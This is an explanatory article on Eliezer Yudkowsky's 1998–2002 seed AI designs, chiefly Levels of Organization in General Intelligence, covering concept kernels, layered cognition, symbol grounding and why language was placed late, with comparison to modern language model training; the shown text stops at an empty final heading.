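# Language as a late layer above concepts in early seed AI designs

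## Seed AI and the papers that described it

A seed AI is an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea in the late 1990s and worked on designs for one between 1998 and 2002, from 2000 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he co-founded. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the fullest version. An AI built to that design would learn to perceive, form concepts and think, and could begin work on its own code, before it could hold a conversation. Real communication with people "might come much later in development".

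The AI systems of the 2020s were developed in roughly the opposite order. Their developers first trained them on enormous amounts of human writing, and skill at programming and extended reasoning grew out of that and further training. This raises the questions of why a designer in 2002 thought language could wait and whether his reasons have held up.

### What a seed AI is

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: AI*, part of a mailing-list argument over whether a seed AI would turn on humanity, that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The definition centers on a loop in which the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create new infrastructure, by which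 he meant nanotechnology.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to an AI makes it better at producing further improvements. Many things improve at an accelerating pace without doing this. Yudkowsky's example in *Levels of Organization* is human culture, in which knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed essentially the same. He called this weak self-improvement because the knowledge grows while the brains producing it stay fixed. A seed AI, however, is part of what it improves. Once it has rewritten one of its components, that component is partly its own work, and anything that later makes the AI more capable, including work by its human programmers, gives it a chance to rewrite the component better.

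He was fairly cautious about how far this would go. A second round of improvements does not guarantee a third, and if the AI has taken over only a few small components, it will contribute little compared with the programmers. He also did not think the history of culture justified predicting exponential growth, either as a minimum for the early stages or as a maximum for the later ones. General intelligence had to come first, and recursive self-improvement, which was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", would follow from it.

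Yudkowsky divided the development of a seed AI into stages he called epochs, to track its progress. One scale measures how well the AI understands code. It starts at the level of an optimizing compiler, which makes programs run faster without changing the methods they use. One step up, an AI would understand what a piece of code is for. For instance, it would see what two versions of the same list have in common when one stores the items side by side in memory and the other connects them with links. Yudkowsky judged this to be already beyond the AI of 2002. Further up, the AI could invent and test new algorithms for its own thinking. At the top, it could connect an abstract account of intelligence to its own source code and add a new kind of mental process. A separate scale tracks who is doing the work, and ends with an AI that makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, but less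 well.

Neither of these scales involves language. He included it only when he graded overall intelligence, where an AI that could not communicate with other minds even primitively, and could not learn to, would not count as "infrahuman", his word for a mind of the human type but well below human level. The design therefore put language late, but an AI would still need it to approach human intelligence.

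### The texts, 1998 to 2002

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a long document on how to build a self-enhancing intelligence in a mailing list post, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*. The document was about half-finished at 210 kilobytes. He was eighteen, according to the birth date in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the Institute did not yet exist. He was replying to Max More, another participant in the AI debates of the time, who had challenged the assertion that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level. In the document, he tried to list every principle that would affect such an AI's path. Its table of contents has a chapter on seed AIs followed directly by one on grounding "vs. symbols and stochastics", so the complaint about symbols was part of the project from the start.

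The 1998 text also introduced "domdules", short for domain modules, which were modeled on the work of the vision scientist David Marr. Marr described sight as a series of layers that extract increasingly high-level features on the way from a flat image to solid objects, with an intermediate stage he called two-and-a-half-dimensional. When a correspondent asked about this, Yudkowsky, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, credited Marr with inventing domdules in advance and added that the project needed "2.5D code". He wanted an AI that perceives programs in layers, as people perceive scenes.

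The same thought runs through *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a strategy document released on 1 January 2000. It called source code the natural domain of AI and compared the human programmer, who has no brain area for code, to a blind painter. The plan set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, with 2005 preferable, and named EURISKO as the best existing example of one. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to improving its own heuristics. By Yudkowsky's account, it did things that no human had done before, in areas from game-playing to computer chip design.

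Yudkowsky still admired EURISKO in 2002, when he complained that AI researchers had treated it as a failed hypothesis rather than reusing its parts. He added that even Lenat's next project, the common-sense knowledge base Cyc, apparently did not build on it. He granted that EURISKO's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, which other programmers could not easily check because the source code was not open.

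Version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* followed on 18 May 2000. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In a calmer notice, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he explained that the paper covered how to build a general intelligence and the problems peculiar to an AI that can rewrite its own source code. The new version also changed his plans. He had expected to need an open-source effort and a whole industry, but in a note added to the plan he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with fewer resources. On 27 July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to a notice on the site of the Foresight Institute, which worked mainly on nanotechnology, the new institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach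 the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

In May 2001 Yudkowsky split the growing text in two. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* kept the theory of how the mind would work. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, dated 15 June (Yudkowsky 2001), dealt with the AI's goals, and how to make an AI that benefits people and continues to do so while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky considered a very rapid rise to superintelligence the most likely outcome. For safety planning he went further, and advised designers to assume that a self-modifying system might start building up complexity without any general intelligence. This assumption is compatible with the 2002 paper's claim that a seed AI yields benefits only once it has some intelligence to use, because the assumption is a safety margin and the claim is a judgement about what would actually work.

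*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted that August, shows how far these ideas were from a running program. The first milestone is that the parts work in isolation. The next is that they work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, which the programmers have planned in advance and can debug as it runs. Later steps include forming the concept of three billiard balls, then of three, and eventually of number, with EURISKO-style heuristics running in the background throughout. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI some way along this track could learn tic-tac-toe. None of the numbered milestones requires the AI to understand English. He thought the remaining work would begin to look more like teaching than programming only after the AI had rewritten itself in machine code.

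*Levels of Organization* appeared as a draft in April 2002 and in print in 2007, as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky presented the paper as the Institute's attempt at a general theory of intelligence. The paper tied the design to neuroscience, cognitive psychology and evolutionary theory, arranged the mind in five layers (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), and left seed AI to the final part.

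Nobody built the AI that these designs describe, so there are no test results, and the case for the designs has to rest on their arguments and on what other people's systems have since done. The Institute launched a programming language for the project, Flare, in July 2001, but Timelines lists it as cancelled in 2003. Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete" on his personal website. He no longer thought the theory in *Levels of Organization* was useful for building an AI from scratch, although he still considered it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

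### The AI that Yudkowsky argued against

Yudkowsky's main target was the semantic net, a classical AI data structure in which symbols get their meaning only from links to other symbols. A programmer might create a symbol named "hamburger", link it to "food" by a relation meaning "is a kind of" and to "bun" by one meaning "contains", and add thousands more entries in the same way. Researchers often wrote such programs in Lisp, a programming language whose basic named token is called an "atom". Yudkowsky thought semantic nets were "poisonous to AI research" because all their apparent meaning comes from the English names, which only the human reader understands. If every token were given a random new name, nobody could work out whether G0025 used to mean "hamburger" or "chair".

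This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean anything if they are defined only by other symbols. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared it to learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds only more characters to look up.

To show how researchers could get into such a position, Yudkowsky imagined a team that wants a machine to do addition but doesn't know how addition works. The team stores facts one at a time, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. Covering every pair of 32-bit numbers this way would take 2⁶⁴ entries, or about eighteen billion billion. A processor doesn't need these entries because it works at a lower level, applying a few simple rules to the digits that cover every case. Yudkowsky thought much of AI had made the same mistake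 with concepts, describing how they appear at a high level and leaving out the mechanisms beneath them.

He conceded that the comparison is unfair in two ways. It does not prove that this mistake caused AI's actual troubles. Also, a Martian who read the addition table without knowing its purpose could notice the regularities and deduce that it was about arithmetic, which he held would be impossible with a semantic net. That last claim is more doubtful than the rest. The renaming test shows that names contribute nothing, but it does not show the same for links, and the more links a token has, the fewer things it could plausibly stand for. Hand-written nets were too small to settle whether enough links could make up for a lack of experience.

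Yudkowsky argued that for a symbol to work as human concepts do, it would have to be made of patterns drawn from sensory experience. Some researchers had tried to repair the nets by wiring them to cameras, but he did not propose this, since it takes the symbols as given and adds the grounding afterwards.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict the next token in large amounts of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each token in the model's vocabulary has an identifying number as arbitrary as G0025. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over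 up to trillions of tokens. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems. Inside the network, each token's number picks out an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or passage. These lists start out random, and training shifts them until similar meanings lie close together, so that "hamburger" ends up nearer to "sandwich" than to "chair". Whatever meaning "hamburger" has for a model trained only on text comes from how people use the word in writing.

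## How concepts come before words in the design

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI would learn the concept of a hamburger before the word. It would first encounter hamburgers, or their equivalent in its simulated world, notice what they had in common and store that as a pattern. It could then use the pattern to recognize other hamburgers or to imagine one unlike any it had met. The word "hamburger" would be a label for the pattern, and the AI could learn the label later or do without it. This order follows from how the five layers in *Levels of Organization* depend on one another.

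### The five layers

The bottom layer is code, the instructions and data structures that programmers write directly. Its counterpart in a person is neurons and their wiring. Yudkowsky wanted very little of the AI's intelligence to sit at this level, and he considered "knowing what not to program" the most important skill for an AI developer. Programmers solve a problem by translating their own thoughts about it into instructions, and he thought this habit had led AI researchers to write concepts and whole chains of reasoning straight into code. The result is usually brittle. Flipping one random bit in a running program can easily crash it, while a similar disturbance to a network of neurons matters much less.

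The modalities sit above the code. A modality is a built-in system of feature detectors for one kind of input, arranged in layers like those in Marr's account of vision. As information moves up through the layers, the detectors turn a scene into a description of objects. The design also requires them to run in reverse, as what Yudkowsky called feature controllers, so that information moving down turns a description into imagery. He thought people picture things this way. He acknowledged that neuroscientists had not established that feature controllers exist, but he found the anatomy encouraging. A cat has roughly a million nerve fibers running to its visual cortex from a relay station on the way from the eye, and about ten million running back, for which there was no agreed explanation.

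A modality holds no knowledge of the world. In Yudkowsky's example, the visual cortex holds no knowledge of butterflies. It keeps perception steady as signals change, so a chess pawn leaning to one side still looks like the same pawn. He drew the same lesson from the psychologist Roger Shepard's explanation of why human eyes have three kinds of color receptor. The light reflected by natural surfaces varies along five to seven dimensions, so three kinds of receptor cannot tell all surfaces apart. But daylight varies along only three dimensions, so three kinds are just enough to correct for its changes and let an object appear the same color from noon to sunset.

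He advised against copying human vision for a young AI, since human vision is enormously complex and suits a world that the AI would have no immediate need to understand. He suggested simulated billiard balls, a Go board of 100 by 100 points or, as the hardest option, program code. The AI would receive accurate information about these small worlds directly, so its programmers would not have to build the machinery that human vision uses to work out which objects the light came from.

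Concepts form the third layer. The AI abstracts them from what it perceives through its modalities and keeps them in long-term storage. It builds thoughts from concepts. Each thought is a structure that creates or alters a mental image, and the AI may never need it again in exactly the same form. Deliberation, the top layer, consists of sequences of thoughts that the AI uses to explain, predict, plan and invent. For instance, if a plan fails for no obvious reason, the failure leaves a gap in the AI's picture of the past, which the AI tries to fill through a series of thoughts.

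| Layer | Contents | Where the contents come from | What it takes from the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Instructions and data structures | Programmers write them | (Runs on the hardware) |
| Modalities | Feature detectors and controllers | Programmers wire them in | Code to run on |
| Concepts | Stored patterns for repeated use | The AI learns them | Experiences, already sorted into features |
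| Thoughts | Structures of concepts for one occasion | The AI invents them | Concepts to combine |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts | The AI's thoughts lead to further thoughts | Thoughts that raise questions and hold attention |

Yudkowsky considered the second-worst error in AI to be confusing what programmers can wire in with what an AI must learn. The worst was implementing a high-level process without the layers beneath it, as with the table of sums. If a programmer typed in a butterfly concept, the AI might be unable to take it apart and modify it, a problem he called opacity. The AI would also lack the related concepts and memories it would have gained by learning about butterflies itself, which he called isolation.

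The lower layers also make learning practical. An AI that received only raw pixel values would have to search through an enormous number of possible patterns to find what a set of objects had in common. With detectors for color, size and position, it has only a short list of properties to check. Concepts narrow the search through thoughts in the same way. To find a way to reach a goal, an AI can look for beliefs that involve the right concepts, which is far easier than comparing one unsorted scene with another.

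### Concept kernels and the red key

The core of a concept is its kernel, the stored pattern the AI abstracts from experience. Yudkowsky set four requirements for it. The AI must be able to use the kernel to recognize instances of the concept, and to alter a mental image so that it becomes an instance. The kernel must also have enough internal structure to combine with other concepts, and the AI must be able to produce it from experience with a realistic amount of computing. He expected the difficulties to multiply, rather than add up, when one representation had to meet all four requirements.

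His simplest example is a game in which the AI must find the keys to a lock among a large number of objects. Red objects open the lock, but the AI does not know this. Suppose that its modality reports color as three numbers from 0 to 100, for red, green and blue, and that it has found five keys so far. (The game is Yudkowsky's, and the numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
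| Key 1 | 82 | 12 | 9 |
| Key 2 | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Key 3 | 85 | 11 | 10 |
| Key 4 | 80 | 15 | 12 |
| Key 5 | 75 | 9 | 15 |
| Center (average) | 80 | 11 | 12 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

If the objects in the game came in all colors equally, the spread on each scale would be about 29. The keys' colors are much closer together, and the AI can store their center and spread as its kernel for red. A new object at (77, 13, 10) is within one spread of the center on every scale, so it counts as red. One at (70, 15, 15) is nearly three spreads too low on the red scale, so it is a poor example. An orange object at (80, 45, 10) is about fourteen spreads out on the green scale and does not count as red at all. The concept therefore has better and worse members, as human concepts do, whereas a strict definition would only have members and non-members.

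The same kernel can turn an imagined lemon red. The AI loads the center, (80, 11, 12), into the controller for surface color, and the lower layers work out the color of each point. If one side of the lemon is in shadow and half as bright, that side comes out at about (40, 6, 6), and the lemon keeps its curve and texture. If the AI had instead set every point of the image to (80, 11, 12), it would have produced a flat red patch in the outline of a lemon.

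The demands begin to conflict here. It is easy to teach a neural network to detect red by showing it many objects that are red and many that are not, but there is no equally obvious way to teach it to make things red. The detector could be used to score the results, but the flat patch would score higher than the realistic lemon, because every point on the patch matches the center of the kernel exactly, while the lemon's shaded side is almost twelve spreads too dark on the red scale. Replacing the lemon with some other red object from memory would also score well.

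Yudkowsky doubted that people learn separate procedures for recognizing red and imagining it. He suspected that a kernel is a single pattern, similar in form to sensory imagery, that a modality can either compare with an image or impose on one. The modality therefore has to work in small, reversible steps, because the AI could not run a detector backward if it were one large, opaque calculation. While editing the paper, he discovered that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had already published the basic idea in 1999. Barsalou had proposed that people form concepts from perceptual experience and combine them to compose mental images, and Yudkowsky gave him full credit.

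In the design, a background process continually checks for clusters of this kind, so the AI doesn't have to be told to look at color. When the process finds a cluster, it interrupts whatever the AI was thinking about. In an email to Goertzel, Yudkowsky explained that the search for a hint can be "simpler and sloppier" than the check that follows, in which the AI goes through the objects and confirms that all the keys are red and the rest are not. He expected the constant searching to use a large share of the AI's computing power.

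Clustering on one feature cannot pick up a rule that links two features, such as a rule that keys must be either large and red or small and green. But even a simple concept helps the AI perceive more than it could before. If the lock accepts a red key, then a green one, then a red one again, the colors of the successful keys form no single cluster, but an AI that already has concepts of red and green can notice that they alternate.

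Relations between concepts can also develop without anyone stating them. A semantic net needs an explicit link to record that a sparrow is a kind of bird. The design needs no such link if the AI's bird concept happens to match everything its sparrow concept matches, because whatever the AI learns about birds will then usually apply to sparrows. Yudkowsky thought an AI would learn most such relations by using its concepts, and would only occasionally need to compare their kernels.

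### Combining concepts

Yudkowsky asked his readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He pictured a pyramid-shaped bulb with smooth edges, but allowed that others might picture a triangular fluorescent tube. He then tried to reconstruct what his mind must have done in the second or less this took.

To picture a "triangular light bulb", a mind has to pick out shape as the relevant part of "triangular", ignoring the color and thickness of a triangle's lines, and apply "triangular" to "light bulb" rather than the reverse. A flat triangle then conflicts with a solid bulb, so "triangle" gives way to the nearby concept "pyramid". A glass pyramid has sharp edges, which people learn early in life to avoid, so the edges become smooth. In the design, the visual modality can settle such conflicts one at a time because it builds an image from the top layer down, deciding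 the overall shape before the details. An AI that had learned "triangle" in isolation, without ever forming "pyramid", would be more likely to get stuck.

The phrase "triangular light bulb" doesn't mention glass or danger. Those ideas came from the concept of a light bulb and the ordinary reaction to seeing sharp glass. Yudkowsky thought a mind with imagery could get a great deal of common sense this way. For example, a mind that can picture someone traveling from A to B and then from B to C can see that the person has traveled from A to C, whereas a program built on stored statements needs a rule for this and countless others like it.

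He offered the light bulb only as an illustration, since people are unreliable observers of their own thinking. He returned to it in a March 2008 blog post, *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, where he said that his mind had flinched from the sharp glass and dealt with it "before I could even think in words". The post also cites experimental evidence that mental images are real. When people judge whether they could rotate one object to match another, the time they take increases in proportion to the angle, as if they were turning a picture at a steady speed.

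Some people report having no mental pictures. A reader commenting on the 2008 post described a former California chess champion who could not visualize anything and played blindfold by remembering facts about which squares were under attack from where. Another commenter said that two or three percent of people report being unable to visualize. These anecdotes and self-reports are evidence, though weak, against a theory in which thoughts work by changing images.

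Imagery in the theory need not be visual. People can reason about "a red object which costs $1000" without picturing it, and Yudkowsky counted this as abstract imagery, to which a picture can be attached later. Goertzel objected that new mathematical ideas sometimes came to him with no image of any kind, and that if perception included abstract objects, he no longer knew how to distinguish it from the rest of thinking. Yudkowsky replied that complex mathematical concepts still come from watching simpler ones interact, which is why nobody discovers the complex ones first. This reply preserves the claim that concepts build on earlier concepts. But Goertzel had a point, because broadening the definition of imagery weakens the argument that an AI has to begin with anything like senses.

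The kernel for red consists of a center and a spread, neither of which could turn a triangle into a pyramid. Yudkowsky guessed that people use many methods for forming concepts and that an AI should too, but he described only one, clustering on a single feature, in enough detail to program.

### Five without a number word

Red is an easy concept because a detector already reports color. To show how an AI could reach a harder one, Yudkowsky used strings of letters. The strings "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" share something that "ndaxfw", "qiqa", "r", "rvm" and "zinw" do not. A person soon sees that it is the number of letters. An AI with no built-in ability to count has no detector that reports number, so it cannot find the answer by concentrating on one feature and ignoring the others. It has to build the concept out of simpler ones:

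1. **Object continuity.** Objects do not vanish or appear from nowhere, and they cannot be in two places at once.
2. **Unique correspondence.** One peg cannot fill two holes, and two pegs will not fit into one.
3. **Complete mapping.** When the AI matches one group with another, it notices anything left over.
4. **One-to-one mapping.** Two groups match if the AI can pair off their members, each with only one partner, and have nothing left over. People would say that the groups have the same number, but the AI can grasp this before it has any numbers.
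5. **A remembered exemplar.** The AI notices that all the right answers in some task pair off exactly with one group it remembers, and it keeps that group as its standard for five.

To test whether the string "hcfrb" has five letters, the AI recalls its standard group, perhaps five billiard balls, and pairs each ball with a letter. If the balls and letters run out together, the string has five letters. A shepherd who knows no number words can check whether the flock is complete in much the same way, using a bag with one pebble for each sheep. The method gives the AI only "five", not "four", "six" or the general idea of number, which *Levels of Organization* leaves out for lack of space.

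Forming a concept in small steps helps an AI locate its mistakes. If it tried to form "five" all at once and got an answer wrong, it could not tell which part of the procedure was at fault. An AI that has already tested unique correspondence on pegs and holes can rely on that part.

A built-in counter would have been much simpler, and Yudkowsky conceded that his version would use far more computing power. But a counter for billiard balls would not count groups of balls, events in two different modalities or the AI's own thoughts unless the programmer had planned for each. Yudkowsky's procedure also has parts that the AI can change. Allowing leftovers in the new group changes "five" to "at least five", and allowing them in the remembered group changes it to "at most five". (*Levels of Organization* mistakenly reverses these.) EURISKO's heuristics had a similar advantage, since Lenat had divided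 them into chunks that the program could rearrange without breaking them.

In his milestones of August 2001, Yudkowsky planned for the programmers to first write a concept of "three billiard balls" by hand and check that the AI could use it. Then they would delete the concept and put the AI in a simulated world where it was useful, to see whether the AI could form it on its own. He expected the general concept of number to be "extremely difficult".

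An AI without language cannot follow an explanation, so its teachers would have to arrange situations in which it needed the concept. Yudkowsky called these microtasks. In one version, the AI faces a series of gates, and at each it must choose among several options by a rule it has to discover. In the billiards world, there might be four groups of balls, each with a button next to it. The AI rolls its own ball against the button of its chosen group, and another ball moves to signal whether the choice was correct. The AI can learn from every gate, but it completes the task only by passing ten in a row at the first attempt. An AI that guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this with two options at each gate, and about a one in a million chance with four.

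Even then, the AI might have learned the wrong concept. If processing a group of five objects takes about 20 milliseconds, the AI could pass every gate by choosing the group that takes about that long. Psychologists met the same problem when an experiment that had seemed to show infants responding to the number of objects turned out to show them responding to the total length of the outlines.

The AI would need to learn some concepts through tasks in which it moves things around. To teach one-to-one mapping, Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI nine pegs and three rooms with four, three and two holes. It would first have to divide the pegs among the rooms, and would find out whether it had divided them correctly only when it tried to fill the holes. The AI would also have to understand what a button, a peg or a room was before it could start, so the programmers might have to put in some temporary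 concepts by hand. He accepted that all this would take a lot of work. People who share a language can avoid much of this work by telling each other the rule.

### Words as tags

In the design, a word is a tag, meaning a sound, written form or gesture that calls up a concept. The tag "five" is short, while the concept behind it includes a remembered group and a procedure for pairing things off. *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles* compares a word to a pointer, which in programming is the address of a location in memory. The word "apple" takes up five bytes, much less data than a drawing of an apple needs, and the rest of the data is already in the listener's mind.

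In April 2001, Yudkowsky gave the example of a green hot dog. A speaker who wants to describe one starts with an image and interprets it with her concepts, arranged so that "green" applies to "hot dog". She replaces each concept with its tag, then uses grammar to put the tags in order, because she can only say one word at a time. Her listener reverses these steps. He recognizes the tags and applies the rule that an adjective before a noun modifies it. "Hot dog" produces an image in his visual cortex, and "green" changes it into an image of a green hot dog. If the arrangement he gets from grammar makes no sense, he can discard it and try another.

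A sentence can communicate a thought only if the speaker and listener have roughly the same concepts and attach roughly the same words to them. The sentence specifies which concepts to use and how to combine them, but the listener has to supply the concepts. Someone who had never formed a concept of green would hear the word only as a sound. In the design, an AI has to acquire concepts before words are useful to it.

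People do learn new concepts from words. Goertzel pointed out that he had learned what the pseudoinverse of a matrix is from a textbook. Yudkowsky answered that a mind can form a concept from the imagery of its own thoughts, which presumably includes thoughts prompted by a textbook. But the reader must already know what a matrix is, and must have learned that from something simpler. In the design, this chain of concepts has to end in ones that came from experience.

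Another remark in the same exchange fits the design less well. To show that people can invent a concept without learning it, Goertzel made up a class of functions with a condition on their third derivative. Yudkowsky replied, "This isn't much of a concept until it has a name," and proposed "dodomorphic fizzbin". The name was a joke, but he may have been serious that the concept needed one. If an abstract concept is of little use until it has a name, then the tag has part of the role that he otherwise gave to the kernel.

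### Symbols with nothing underneath

In 2001 Yudkowsky described the LISP tokens of classical AI as placeholders for concepts that the programs never had. A classical program with a symbol for "hamburger" may recognize the correctly typed word, but it has no other way to recognize a hamburger. In his view, this is why nobody could decipher a semantic net after its tokens were renamed at random.

Renaming would not damage the AI in the key game in this way, because its concept of red never had a name. A programmer who found the unlabeled kernel could show the AI a few hundred objects, see which ones matched and soon work out what the kernel was for. The programmer could identify the concept of five in the same way, since it would match five balls, five letters and five pegs. The comparison is a good argument that a kernel is enough to give a symbol meaning, but it doesn't settle whether a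 symbol can get meaning in any other way.

In April 2002, Goertzel said he did not see why a young AI could not learn from the internet a little at a time. Yudkowsky answered with Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, and added that Chinese web pages would not help a learner who was also blind and deaf. He thought such an AI could detect links, directories and recurring characters, but that these patterns were too simple to teach it much. The meaning of the pages was far richer, but it was in a form meant for humans, and he saw no series of small steps that would lead the AI to it.

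The renaming argument concerns whether text alone contains enough information to settle what its words refer to, while the reply to Goertzel concerns whether a learner could extract that information gradually, starting from easy patterns. Either objection could hold without the other, since the information might be in the text with no practical way to learn it, or an AI might make steady progress through the text and still not know what a hamburger is.

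## Why language was left for later

Yudkowsky did not believe that an AI could learn from web pages, but that doesn't mean an AI could think without language. People talk to themselves as they work through problems, which gives a designer some reason to build the same habit into a thinking machine. In *Levels of Organization*, he concluded that inner speech may be useful in a human mind, but that a designer could find other ways to serve the same purpose. This meant only that language could be added later, and his reasons for delaying it came from his views on how to teach an AI and on what an AI would naturally be good at.

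### Thinking without inner speech

A speaker has to turn her arrangement of concepts into a sequence of words for her listener. People also constantly form sentences when thinking alone, though this seems unnecessary without a listener. Yudkowsky wanted to know why they do it, and whether an AI would have to do it too.

His explanation was that thought and language evolved together. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it builds new abilities out of whatever is already there. He thought human thinking relies on the senses partly because the brain already had large areas for seeing and hearing. Language likewise used abilities that had evolved for thinking, and thinking could then use abilities that had evolved for speaking. Nobody can now separate the two in a human mind. But a designer can plan ahead and change several parts at once, so an AI does not have to develop in the order that humans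 did.

Yudkowsky also had a guess about how language began. The linguist Derek Bickerton had proposed that human ancestors went through a stage of "protolanguage", with words but no grammar. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon objected that this did not explain why no other species had reached that stage, since other animals can also connect what they perceive through different senses. Yudkowsky noted that even a rat can learn to respond to a signal with a particular action. He suspected that the hard part is for a signal to call up a concept when nothing it applies to is present. For instance, someone who hears that the key is red must keep the idea of a red key in mind while looking through objects of other colors. He thought this ability might have evolved because it was useful for thinking, in which case language depends on an ability that came before it.

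An AI designer has more reason to worry about what thinking borrowed from language, and he suggested several possibilities. Inner speech might turn thoughts into something a person can hear, making them easier to notice and remember. The mechanism that turns other people's sentences into mental images might do the same for a person's own thoughts. Or people might understand themselves as they understand others, by listening to what they say. He also allowed that inner speech might have no function and be a by-product of how the mind evolved.

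An AI without inner speech would still need a way to examine its own thoughts. For example, if the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so an AI that simply followed the reasoning would loop forever. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently capable AI would notice the repetition, sort the repeated thoughts into two kinds and work out that each kind always leads to the other. The AI must be able to observe its thoughts to do this, but they do not have to be in English. It might even observe them better than people observe their own, because computers can keep exact records of what a program did, while people cannot observe how they form a memory or direct their attention.

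The AI would also need to track what each concept applies to. English does this partly through word order, as in "triangular light bulb", and partly through words such as "that", which in "That is a telephone" picks out something the listener already has in mind. A program could store these connections directly, as links from concepts to objects, without needing grammar.

This depends on the designer reproducing everything that language does for human thought, and Yudkowsky could only guess what that was. He had criticized early AI researchers for leaving out the senses without asking what sensory abilities contribute to intelligence. He also warned that anyone who simplifies the human design should worry about leaving out something important. Inner speech could be another such omission, though he did ask what it was for. If he had missed one of its functions, the AI would think badly, and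 its programmers would have trouble tracing the problem to the lack of language.

### Knowledge an AI can rework

Programmers can save an AI a great deal of learning by giving it ready-made concepts. But the AI may be unable to modify these concepts (opacity), and it will lack the related concepts it would have picked up while learning them (isolation). Both problems are especially serious for a seed AI, which is supposed to improve its own parts. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that can form a concept by itself can probably also extend it or adapt it to a new problem, because it can use the same processes for both. He thought this principle applied to much more than concepts.

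If programmers gave an AI a grammar and a dictionary of ten thousand English words, it could find the subject and verb of a sentence. But the grammar would be someone else's code, and the AI would have no concepts for most of the words. In an April 2001 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky argued that knowing how the parts of a thought fit together is no help "if there are no concepts to construct it with".

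In the same message, Yudkowsky described human language as an innate knowledge of syntax, which people combine with knowledge of what words could sensibly mean. He did not insist on building an equivalent into an AI. In June 2000, he had called his method "quite agnostic" about which layers of a mind programmers should write and which the mind should learn. By 2002 he was more definite about most of the layers, and suggested that language might be an ordinary skill the AI could learn without special machinery. An AI can only learn language this way if it is already good at learning, which is a reason for language to come late.

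This is a good argument against hand-coding language into an AI, but a weaker one against letting an AI learn through language. An AI that understands a sentence builds the thought from its own concepts, so it can modify the result, and opacity is not a problem. Isolation could still be a problem, because an AI that was only told that a hand has five fingers would miss everything it might have learned about "five" from pegs and holes.

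However, teachers can deal with this by setting exercises. Yudkowsky also accepted temporary hand-made concepts, as long as the programmers made them with versions of the AI's own concept-forming tools and the AI replaced them as early as possible. An AI could probably treat early lessons in English the same way, once it had enough concepts to follow them. The argument supports teaching the first concepts without words, but it does not settle how long the AI should go on learning without language.

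### Simpler worlds

Much of human language is about things people can see and touch, and an AI would need similar senses to form the same concepts from experience. Yudkowsky thought building such senses was too much to attempt at the start. In nonhuman primates, vision takes up about half of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and neuroscientists had identified more than thirty visual areas in the macaque.

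Human vision also saves on computing. People see sharply only near the center of their view, and seeing equally sharply everywhere would take 10,000 times as many cells. But the brain's map of an object changes wildly as the object moves across the view, and the brain still has to recognize it. Evolution could cope with this complication, but he thought it would turn complex design problems into nightmares for human programmers.

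He therefore suggested starting with senses that have the same resolution everywhere. His Go board would have 10,000 points, compared with 361 on a standard board and about a million fibers in the human optic nerve. The billiard-ball world would be easier still. The code in his third option would be interpreted, meaning another program runs it step by step.

An AI that sees a simple world accurately might miss something valuable about dealing with a messier one. Yudkowsky considered making the AI's view less accurate so that, like people, it would need machinery to work out what was really there. But the programmers would have to write the code that blurred its view of the billiard balls and the code that sharpened it again, and he expected the two to cancel out. He allowed that an AI might gain something by learning to do the sharpening itself.

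The worlds still had to be unpredictable in some ways, with events that unfold in real time and objects made of parts. He acknowledged that this approach relied heavily on his theory, since the programmers would have to know which features of real experience mattered. He replied that copying human vision without understanding its role in intelligence would be no safer.

An AI that learned only in a simple world of billiard balls would have concepts of balls, collisions and groups, but very few for the things people usually talk about, so most English words would mean nothing to it. It could still learn enough language to understand "the red ball hit the green one". Starting in a simple world is therefore a reason to delay ordinary conversation, but not all use of language.

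In June 1999, Emlyn O'Regan, who had been reading *Coding a Transhuman AI*, asked Yudkowsky whether the AI would start in a simple simulated space or go straight to full vision and natural language. Yudkowsky rejected both options. He replied that an AI needs a sensory environment but not an artificial one, because it is already at home in code, which he considered the most elegant and complex domain humanity had found. By 2002 he had come to want simulated worlds, and he considered a sense for code the most difficult of the three to build.

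### Perceiving code

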